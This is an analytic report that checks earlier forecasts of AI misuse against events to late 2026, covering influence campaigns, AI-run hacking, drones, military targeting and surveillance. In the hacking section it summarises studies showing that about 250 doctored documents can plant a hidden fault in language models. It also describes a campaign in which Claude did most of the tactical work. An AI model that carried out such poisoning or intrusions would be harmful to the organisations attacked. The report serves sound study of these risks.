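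In both cases AI produced the bait, but neither depended on a trading system that had learned to mislead other traders. Confirming Wellman's claim would require a regulator or court to describe such a system. This is a demanding test because the contributors expected the manipulation to be hard to detect, and American spoofing law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if a program found the tactic by itself. The workshop's window runs to 2042, so the claim remains open.

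### Influence campaigns

Much of the public evidence on AI and propaganda comes from OpenAI, which has reported since 2024 on covert campaigns that used its models. It scores many of them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. A campaign that stays on one platform and finds no wider audience scores 1.

The early scores were low, and so were some later ones. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, scored above 2. CyberScoop reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had given scores of 1 and 2 to China-linked campaigns against American data centres. Another campaign, which scored 1, spread false claims about a breach of ChatGPT users' data, and OpenAI found that most of the posts drew little or no response.

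A campaign called Newstop Africa used an AI newsreader but still struggled to attract a following. In August 2025, OpenAI counted 172 followers for the campaign's main X account, where no post had more than four retweets. The campaign's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them further or that news media had cited them.

Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026, which it calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", did better (OpenAI, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*; Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In the first, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and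 write scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fabrications reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

In the second, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million followers on Facebook. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, but hardly anyone liked, viewed or answered them.

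Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI scored the Russian operation at 5, higher than any it had disrupted before. It is hard to credit AI with the rise from 2 to 5 in about two years, so the rise does not clearly vindicate the exercises. According to the same report, the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. The centre's local employees appear to have written much of its published research themselves. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that efforts to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI itself judged that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence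 operations of the pre-AI age".

Automation was the exercises' main concern, but in the Iranian case the most automated part was the least successful. The parts that worked needed a plausible institution, a willing editor or an unwitting employee, although AI probably made all of these easier to exploit.

OpenAI's evidence has the same gaps as other developers' threat reports. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI has a stake in the debate over data centres because it wants to build them, and that engagement is an imperfect measure of impact. Engagement is a particularly poor measure for the floods of noise that Brundage and colleagues described, because a flood of comments can bury real information even if nobody likes any of them. The Iranian comments show that propagandists generate text in bulk, but not that the comments made real information harder to find.

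Some of the political predictions also fit events less closely than their headings suggest. Under "Automating influence campaigns", Brundage and colleagues described software that analyses social networks to find influential people. This came true only in part, because the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to help them approach editors, which serves a similar purpose by a different method. The prediction of personalised disinformation in swing districts remains unresolved. The best-known attempt to mislead American voters with AI used the same recording for everyone, a clone of Joe Biden's voice telling New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the January 2024 primary. The manipulation of feeds hardly counts as a prediction, because Brundage and colleagues cited an experiment, published in 2014, in which Facebook had altered the feeds of more than half a million users.

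### Effects on elections

This evidence does not show whether AI has changed how people vote. Engagement shows that people saw or shared something, but not that it changed their minds, and in an election there is no clean way to compare voters who saw a message with similar voters who did not.

Even with a clean comparison, an effect large enough to decide an election could be too small to detect. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and one candidate wins by 1,000 votes. A campaign that persuades 501 people to switch sides reverses the result by moving only half a percent of the voters. A researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, at the usual level of statistical significance, would need about 157,000 people who saw the messages and another 157,000 who did not, far more people than voted in the district. For a shift of five percentage points, about 1,600 people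 in each group would be enough. Studies of persuasion can therefore rule out large effects much more easily than small ones.

This uncertainty affects the exercises differently because they made different claims. Brundage and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far political bots succeeded in shaping opinion, and that targeted advertising "might" shape elections. The swing-district scenario describes what the propagandists are trying to do, but not whether they succeed. It would be unfair to call these passages overstated.

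The Arizona contributors were bolder, and part of their case was weak even in 2017. They wrote that machine learning had reportedly helped influence the outcome of recent American presidential elections, and their reading list included the website of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for the Trump campaign. Britain's data regulator investigated the firm and reported in 2020 that it had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The handout's larger claim, that persuasion technology would put "massive power in the hands of a few", implies effects that ought to be large enough to see. The campaigns OpenAI has described fall far short of that. The forecast period has years left, but so far the claim looks overstated.

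The strongest evidence on the other side comes from people dismissing real material as fake, rather than from voters believing forgeries. Brundage and colleagues predicted that convincing forgeries would make it easier for people to deny genuine evidence against them, and the London delegates made the same point about criminal investigations and public institutions. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport. The claim was easy to refute because thousands of people had been there and plenty of other footage existed. It would be much harder to refute someone who denied the only recording of a private conversation.

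This kind of harm can occur without a successful deepfake, and engagement figures for fake posts do not measure it. If it is growing, *Malicious Use* and the London delegates may have been more accurate about politics than the failed propaganda campaigns suggest.

### Verdicts

The verdicts below are judgements from the evidence above, not findings of a published study. Only the Malicious Use report's claims about capability are judged as of February 2023, when its five-year limit ended. By then ChatGPT could hold a long conversation and write in a requested style. Fake video was less advanced. A March 2022 clip that seemed to show Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender was crude enough for many viewers to recognise as fake.

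| Claim | Type | Exercise | At its horizon | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can write tailored messages and hold long, convincing conversations | Capability | Malicious Use | Happened | Happened |
| AI can produce highly realistic fake video of leaders | Capability | Malicious Use | Happened in part; good results took specialist work | Happened |
| Synthetic audio and video become completely indistinguishable from real recordings | Capability | Arizona | Not yet due | Still open |
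| Criminals use AI to automate the deception of victims | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline | Happened |
| Criminals impersonate relatives on interactive video calls | Use | London | Due about 2034 | Happened in part; the reported losses involve cloned voices |
| Phishers tailor messages and learn automatically from the responses | Use | London | Due about 2034 | Happened in part; scammers test phrasings themselves |
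| Finely targeted AI fraud becomes typical | Scale | Malicious Use | No deadline | Happened in part; about 4% of losses reported to the FBI |
| Propagandists send personalised disinformation to swing voters | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline | Still open |
| Propagandists use AI to find and approach influential people | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline | Happened in part; AI helped with the approach |
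| Floods of generated content bury real information | Consequence | Malicious Use | No deadline | Still open; bulk generation happens, burial not shown |
| Forgeries make genuine evidence easier to deny | Consequence | Malicious Use, London | No deadline; about 2034 | Happened in part; people try it, with unknown success |
| Persuasion technology gives a few people massive power | Consequence | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Still open; overstated so far |
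| Adaptive trading systems manipulate markets | Use | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Still open |
| Manipulation subverts the basic functions of capital markets | Consequence | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Still open; not reached |

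## Automated hacking

In early 2023, most of the exercises' predictions about hacking would have looked overblown. By December 2026, AI models could break into a defended test network unaided, and the American government was responding to AI-assisted attacks on its own agencies. The worst outcomes the exercises described have not happened.

### What they expected

Brundage and colleagues applied the argument they had made about phishing to the rest of hacking. If AI did some of the skilled work, the same people could attack more targets. Phishing aside, they expected attackers to use AI or exploit its weaknesses in seven ways:

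- finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them
- running intrusions, which includes evading detection and reacting to what defenders do
- handling criminals' routine work, such as processing payments or talking to ransomware victims
- choosing victims by estimating their wealth and willingness to pay
- swamping a website with bots that click and browse like people
- data poisoning, or tampering with the material a model learns from, to damage it or plant a hidden fault
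- copying a company's private model by sending it inputs and studying its outputs

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) illustrated automated hacking with a story about ransomware, malware that locks people's data until they pay. In the story, researchers use neural networks to find software flaws faster, which makes large companies and parts of some Western governments safer. After a year or two, criminal groups in eastern Europe adopt the same methods and release "WannaLaugh". Most fully patched computers resist it, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices. Tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Software makers finally stop the outbreak with a countermeasure that wrecks millions more devices.

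The Arizona contributors worried more about governments. In the Origins Project handout they described an "autonomous cyber warrior", a weapon that a state would release into an enemy network too isolated for anyone to control it from outside. The program would have to hide, copy itself, learn the network's layout and choose when to attack. They thought such weapons would probably start to appear in less than 15 years (before early 2032). A 2016 DARPA contest had shown that hacking programs were still much worse than human experts, but the contributors expected them to catch up quickly, as chess and Go programs had.

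They also thought small criminal groups could get toolkits that automated the most skilled kinds of cybercrime. In their worst case, rival systems would take over vulnerable machines, lose contact with their owners and go on fighting, causing "a massive degradation of the functionality of the Internet and modern society". The damage would last until people had built new, secure infrastructure.

### The record at February 2023

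When Malicious Use came out in February 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Their examples came from researchers testing systems to make them safer. They also cited a survey at the Black Hat security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within twelve months.

Five years later, little had changed. In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that members of criminal forums were sharing simple malicious programs they had written with ChatGPT's help. One member said his was the first script he had written. A person still had to pick a target, break in and run the program. Software companies could buy tools that used machine learning to flag suspicious code, as they already could in 2018.

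On the public evidence, a strict marker would therefore have been right to give this list no full hits in February 2023. But that evidence was incomplete because, as Brundage and colleagues had pointed out, investigators often cannot tell whether AI, a person or a simple script did the work.

### The record since

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a group using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent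 two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

People still chose the targets and made the final decisions about what to steal. They also had to check the model's output, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a major discovery. Even so, Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI, which supports the low mark for 2023.

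There are reasons not to rely on this account alone. It includes no technical details, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let outsiders check it. Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, helped write Malicious Use, so people who made the prediction run the company that reported that it had come true.

More independent evidence comes from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the American government's civilian networks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 30 November, reports "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI-driven toolkits against federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the toolkits let attackers move faster and reach more organisations, but the attackers use the same techniques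 and exploit the same flaws as before. This closely matches what Brundage and colleagues meant when they predicted that AI would expand existing threats.

The alert gives no numbers, and Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that the agency would not say how many federal bodies were affected. Greig also mentions recent breaches at several federal departments, but a breach counts here only if someone has linked it to AI.

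The best evidence of capability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. Its hardest test so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and was built without a deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

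AISI had spent five months building the network. GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, lists:

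- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

However, AISI thinks that a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results. The test settles a claim about the models' capability, but it cannot show how they would do against defenders who try to stop them.

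Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted that hacking would become more automated, but they were less accurate about the kind of AI attackers would use. They expected attackers to build specialised systems, particularly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The Astra models and Claude are instead general-purpose language models. Attackers can rent the same product that accountants and students use, which makes AI hacking easier to take up but also lets the developer notice it and close the account.

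The number of known software flaws has risen sharply too. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites the security company VulnCheck, which counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of them with AI's help. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, up from fewer than 700 in 2025.

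### One claim, marked twice

Brundage and colleagues wrote that more sophisticated AI hacking tools might perform much better than earlier automated ones. A fair test would be whether a program can get through a defended network by working out new approaches when the standard ones fail. No public evidence showed a program doing this by February 2023, when the forecast period ended, so the claim had not come true in time. As of December 2026, the Zero Energy results meet the test.

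Much of the progress came in a short period at the end. AISI measures it by the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 AISI had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows about sixfold at the second, so two careful checkers working a year apart could reach opposite conclusions about the same prediction.

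The Claude campaign came about two and a half years after the forecast period in Malicious Use ended, so anyone who read the paper as a timetable would have prepared too early. Taking the 2023 result as proof that there was no danger would have been a worse mistake, because it would have left a company poorly prepared in 2026.

### Criminal routines, poisoned models and copied models

The other predictions have been less accurate. In an extortion campaign that Anthropic described in August 2025, Claude analysed stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. That year a ransomware service called Global Group advertised to other criminals a chatbot that would negotiate with victims, though the advertisement does not prove that the chatbot worked.

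Neither case shows a machine choosing victims by their wealth. The extortionist's model set the price after the break-in, and people picked the targets of the espionage campaign. The closest thing so far to bots that overwhelm a website by acting like people has been a side effect of collecting text and images for AI. Companies doing this have sent enough automated traffic to Wikipedia and similar sites to strain their servers, but they were not trying to shut the sites down.

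Data poisoning was already happening on a small scale when Malicious Use appeared. Google reported that spammers made at least four large attempts to mistrain Gmail's spam filter around the start of 2018. In February 2023, just as the forecast period ended, researchers showed that they could have tampered with 0.01% of a large public collection of training images for about $60. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 doctored documents could plant a hidden fault in language models of several sizes. The capability is well established, but the attempts on Gmail are not enough to support the claim about use, which would require a confirmed case of someone damaging a widely used model.

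Model copying has led to open disputes between companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek that month. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, on their own models, so the dispute is about permission. These are accusations by competitors, and no court has ruled on them in Anthropic's favour.

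Whether the prediction by Brundage and colleagues came true depends on whether it is judged by its heading or its explanation. The heading refers to extracting a system's capabilities, which describes distillation well. The explanation is narrower and concerns working out a model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training. Researchers had done this to simple commercial models in 2016, and in 2024 another team recovered one layer of some OpenAI models. One layer is a small part of a model, so the prediction counts as partly correct.

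### Why the catastrophe has not followed

Nothing on the scale of WannaLaugh has happened, possibly because defenders have the same tools. The large number of newly recorded flaws is partly good news, since companies can repair the flaws that researchers report to them. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes how the British government has begun testing advanced models in its own cyber defence, but this doesn't show that AI has prevented a major attack. The steady 1.4% doesn't show this either, because defenders may be keeping up or attackers may have more flaws than they need.

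Developers have also restricted access, as Brundage and colleagues expected. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, only to vetted experts. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign as it identified them over about ten days. Neither measure works on a model that people can download and run themselves. In tests during 2025, AISI found that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones at hacking. It later found a smaller gap, but warned that this might not hold for the most recent advances. Restrictions therefore probably give defenders months to prepare, and how they use that time matters a great deal.

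It may also be too soon to tell. The models that beat Zero Energy appeared in the autumn of 2026, and downloadable models will reach that level in 2027 if they stay six to ten months behind. In the WannaLaugh story, criminals took a year or two to adopt what defenders already had, so a quiet 2026 is to be expected if the story is right.

There is still good reason to think the story was overstated. The name WannaLaugh plays on WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, infected more than 200,000 computers and brought in roughly $140,000. WannaLaugh infects about a thousand times as many machines. Only a few hundred of WannaCry's victims, well under 1%, are known to have paid, but about one in ten of WannaLaugh's would have to pay for the story to hold. Better tools for finding flaws could explain a larger outbreak, but not why so many more people would pay. Criminals can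 also earn more, with less attention from the police, by attacking a few organisations that urgently need to keep operating.

There is a different obstacle to the lasting war between programs feared in Arizona. The attacks that Anthropic described depended on a very large model running in a data centre. A program that spreads by itself through household devices cannot carry such a model, and one that relies on a company's servers can be cut off. An autonomous weapon of the kind the handout describes would need a capable model small enough to run inside the network it attacks. If models keep shrinking, such a model could exist well before 2032.

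There seems to have been no disaster so far mainly because too little time has passed, though restricted access has helped a little. An attack as large as WannaLaugh would have been doubtful in any year.

### Verdicts

As before, these verdicts are judgements based on the evidence above, and only the capability claims from Malicious Use had a deadline of February 2023. For the others, the fourth column shows what was publicly known by then.

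| Claim | Type | Exercise | February 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up finding flaws and writing code to exploit them | Capability | Malicious Use | Happened in part; tools flagged suspicious code | Happened |
| AI hacking tools perform much better than earlier automated ones | Capability | Malicious Use | Did not happen by the horizon | Happened |
| Attackers use AI to run intrusions | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; only simple experiments known | Happened |
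| Criminals automate routine tasks | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; only simple experiments known | Happened in part; ransom demands and notes |
| Criminals use AI to choose victims by wealth | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; no clear case | Still open |
| Human-like bots overwhelm a service | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; no clear case | Still open; overloads so far are side effects |
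| Attackers poison consumer models | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; attempts on Gmail's filter | Happened in part; feasible, but no confirmed serious damage |
| Rivals copy private models through their outputs | Use | Malicious Use | No deadline; researchers had copied simple models | Happened in part; disputed cases copy abilities, not parameters |
| Ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices | Consequence | Malicious Use (WannaLaugh) | No deadline; nothing close | Still open; scale looks overstated |
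| States have autonomous cyber weapons | Capability | Arizona | Due early 2032 | Still open; known attacks rely on outside servers |
| Automated toolkits reach small criminal groups | Use | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Happened in part; toolkits in use, users' size unknown |
| Fighting between programs does lasting damage to the internet | Consequence | Arizona | Due by 2042 | Still open; not reached |

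## Drones, autonomous weapons and surveillance

Armies and governments have done most of what the exercises warned about with armed robots and automated surveillance. Several of the exercises treated terrorists and lone attackers as the main danger, so they often predicted the weapons correctly but not who would use them. They correctly predicted that governments would use automated surveillance, and one of their stories described something Chinese police were already doing.

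### What they expected

Brundage and colleagues listed five ways in which AI could change physical attacks:

- Terrorists turn commercial products, such as drones or self-driving cars, into weapons.
- Unskilled people gain abilities that used to take training, for example from rifles that aim themselves.
- One person does the damage of many, for example by launching a fleet of armed drones.
- Swarms of robots coordinate an attack faster than people could direct it.
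- Attackers strike from far away, or long after they have left, even where no radio signal can reach the weapon.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) describes a fictional attack in which a cleaning robot enters a ministry in Berlin through the underground car park. It is the same brand as the ministry's own robots, so it follows them into a lift and spends part of the day collecting litter. When it recognises the finance minister, it drives up to her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam where somebody bought it with cash.

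Brundage and colleagues thought some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups and individuals, as mass shootings do. They also expected attackers to gain a temporary advantage over defenders, because anyone can buy a drone but protecting every crowd from drones is expensive.

The London delegates ranked driverless vehicles used as weapons among their six most serious threats, above attack drones and stolen military robots. Terrorists had recently driven into crowds in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York. With self-driving cars, one person could stage several such attacks without recruiting drivers. The delegates thought barriers would stop many of these attacks.

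The short film "Slaughterbots" reached far more people than any of the workshops. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made it in 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In the film, unidentified attackers use palm-sized drones with facial recognition and small explosive charges to kill politicians and students. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who helped write *Malicious Use*, replied that such drones were feasible but that the story was unrealistic, because governments would have to mass-produce the weapons, let terrorists get hold of them and fail to develop any defence.

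The Arizona contributors, who included Russell and Elon Musk, argued in the Origins Project handout that competition would make armies assess threats and respond so fast that human oversight would tend to drop out. They also feared that a false signal, whether an honest mistake or planted by a third party, could start a large war if nobody had time to check it. A 2012 Pentagon directive required weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the contributors doubted that this requirement could survive the pressure for speed.

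Accidental escalation of this kind was outside the scope of *Malicious Use*, so it counts neither for nor against Brundage and colleagues.

### Drones

Some of the technology appeared before the *Malicious Use* deadline of February 2023. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, which could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a human target by itself. Israel's army reportedly used a swarm of AI-guided drones in Gaza in May 2021.

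The closest match to the cleaning robot scenario came in November 2020, when Israeli agents killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist. According to The New York Times, they had left a machine gun in a parked pickup truck, and a marksman more than 1,000 miles away fired it over a satellite link. Software corrected the aim for the signal delay and the movement of Fakhrizadeh's car. The match is only partial, because a person chose the victim and fired the gun, and a state intelligence service ran the operation.

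Since then, the war in Ukraine has produced the most evidence. Both sides jam radio signals, so pilots often lose contact with their drones just before impact. With AI guidance, the pilot flies the drone close to a target and marks the target on the screen, then software tracks it and steers the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

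In this arrangement a person still chooses the target, but some drones can choose their own. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. Outsiders can't tell how common such attacks have become, because the wreckage rarely shows whether a person or software made the final decision. Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. From 2024, both sides flew drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control until impact.

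Swarms have so far been small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units were using software that lets a few drones, typically three, decide among themselves when each should strike. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia to attack air bases in June 2025, but President Zelensky said that each had its own pilot.

Brundage and colleagues were right, at least at first, that defending against drones would be expensive. In late 2023 the American navy was shooting down drones worth a few thousand dollars with missiles that cost about $2 million each. They also suggested that defenders might build drones to catch other drones, but that these might be too expensive. Ukraine now makes interceptor drones for a few thousand dollars each, although they destroy their targets instead of catching them.

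### Terrorists and driverless vehicles

*Malicious Use* deserves little credit for predicting that terrorists would use commercial drones, because Islamic State was already dropping grenades from hobby drones in 2017. In August 2018, attackers set off two explosive drones near President Maduro at a parade in Caracas, and armed groups in the Sahel and drug cartels in Mexico have since adopted similar weapons. People usually steer these drones by hand, and attackers have little reason to add AI when a cheap drone with a camera is enough.

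Attackers have also sought help from chatbots. Police said a soldier who blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, in what the FBI called an act of terrorism. Prosecutors said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. These cases fit the prediction that AI would give unskilled people new abilities, and they fit it better than the self-aiming rifle does. But it is unclear whether either man learned anything he could not have found with a search engine.

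The Las Vegas bomber and the man who killed 14 people with a rented truck in New Orleans the same day both drove the vehicles themselves. It is easier to find cases of people attacking driverless taxis than using them as weapons; protesters in Los Angeles burned several in June 2025. A terrorist who wanted to use one would have to defeat its safety systems, as the London delegates pointed out, and its operator could notice and stop it remotely, so renting a truck is simpler. The delegates rated attacks with driverless vehicles as highly achievable, which looks too confident so far, but they were looking ahead to about 2034 and may yet be right.

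### Targeting in the Iran war

The best evidence on the loss of human oversight comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The total had reached 13,000 after a month. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers turn it into lists of targets.

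A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams worked at once and had probably prepared some targets in advance, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small". In April 2024, +972 Magazine had reported that Israeli officers selecting targets in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants.

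On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count. Other reports put the number of children at 123. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

Journalists who have described those findings broadly agree on the cause. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that investigators blamed old intelligence and satellite images, and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that the site had changed but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that also found a rushed process and drastic cuts to the teams that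 protect civilians. O'Connor cites former officials who say that the AI-supported systems used in the war largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

Both accounts can be right, because software can work as designed and still pass on an outdated record. Armies made this mistake before they had AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA relied on outdated maps. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could produce such errors faster.

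The Arizona contributors were therefore partly right. People still approved the strikes, but apparently with too little time, or too few colleagues, to catch an error that a current photograph might have exposed. Officials chose to cut the civilian-protection teams, and competition with an enemy does not explain that choice. The American command has since tightened its procedures, partly by using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

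Musk was a named contributor to the handout's pages on war. Nine years later, the Pentagon was using Grok, his company's AI model, within Maven for operations against Iran, according to a government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

### False alarms and nuclear war

An incident in the spring of 2026 closely resembles the other Arizona fear. An analyst at an American special operations command asked an AI system what a Chinese ship near the Middle East was carrying. The system wrongly answered that the cargo included parts that could help build a nuclear weapon, and the analyst put this in a report. The military sent planes and prepared to board the ship before anyone found the mistake, according to *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* (Walker, 2026), which relays a CNN story.

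An unnamed source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and boarding a ship need not lead to war. If the account is right, the incident fits the handout's description of an "unfortunate false positive" quite well. The contributors mostly imagined misleading signals about what an enemy was doing or planning, whereas here the army's own analyst introduced the error by trusting a chatbot-style answer.

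A second accident directly involved two nuclear powers, India and Pakistan. During their fighting in May 2025, an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills, a site linked to its nuclear programme. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) reports that India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, says the drone had been searching for radars and ran out of fuel. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the fighting stopped within days. If he is right about the cause, the accident is weak evidence about AI, but it shows how an unmanned weapon can send a signal that nobody intended.

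The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran workshops on this subject outside the seven exercises. In a 2018 report based on those workshops, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn looked ahead to 2040. Their main worry was that if AI made it easier to find submarines and mobile launchers, a country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first. The AI wouldn't need to be able to launch missiles, and the fear alone could create this pressure even if the AI didn't work. They also thought better intelligence could make war less likely by reassuring each side about the other.

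No public evidence shows that AI has made any country's nuclear forces vulnerable in this way. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement does not cover the intelligence those people receive, which is where the error about the Chinese ship arose.

### Surveillance

Brundage and colleagues argued that authoritarian governments already collected data on most of their citizens but could not afford to examine it all. AI would cut the cost and help officials decide whom to watch. In the accompanying story, a man called Avinash writes angry posts about corruption and buys materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs. A police officer comes to his workplace and tells him that a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him. When Avinash objects, the officer says there is no arguing with 99.9%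 accuracy.

A surveillance system that is 99.9% accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it checks 10 million people, of whom 100 are planning violence, and is right about 99.9% of each group. It will flag nearly all of the 100, but also about 10,000 people who are not planning violence. Only about 1% of the people it flags are planning violence.

Something like this had happened before the story appeared. According to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, in western China, as suspicious during one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps. Human Rights Watch examined an app connected to the platform and found that it flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity. Much of the software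 the group could examine applied simple rules, so the example is stronger evidence about automated suspicion than about machine learning.

A case in Moscow is closer to Avinash's. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police apparently used facial recognition to identify and find him, and arrested him a week later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. Also in 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters.

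Predictive policing has worked less well in democracies. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions of where and when crimes would occur in Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than half a percent matched a reported crime. Los Angeles and Chicago had dropped their best-known prediction programmes by 2020. Inaccurate systems can still do harm, because police can stop the people the systems flag.

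Surveillance and coercion was the clearest threat to emerge from Threatcasting West. Johnson and colleagues expected criminals, terrorists and states to combine social media, medical records and camera footage into profiles they could use to blackmail people. In one story, a stranger on a London train shows a Goldman Sachs programmer a compromising video and demands that she add code to the bank's trading system. In another, a Chinese student in Oregon discovers that a government program, with her parents' help, has been deleting her messages to keep her away from new friends.

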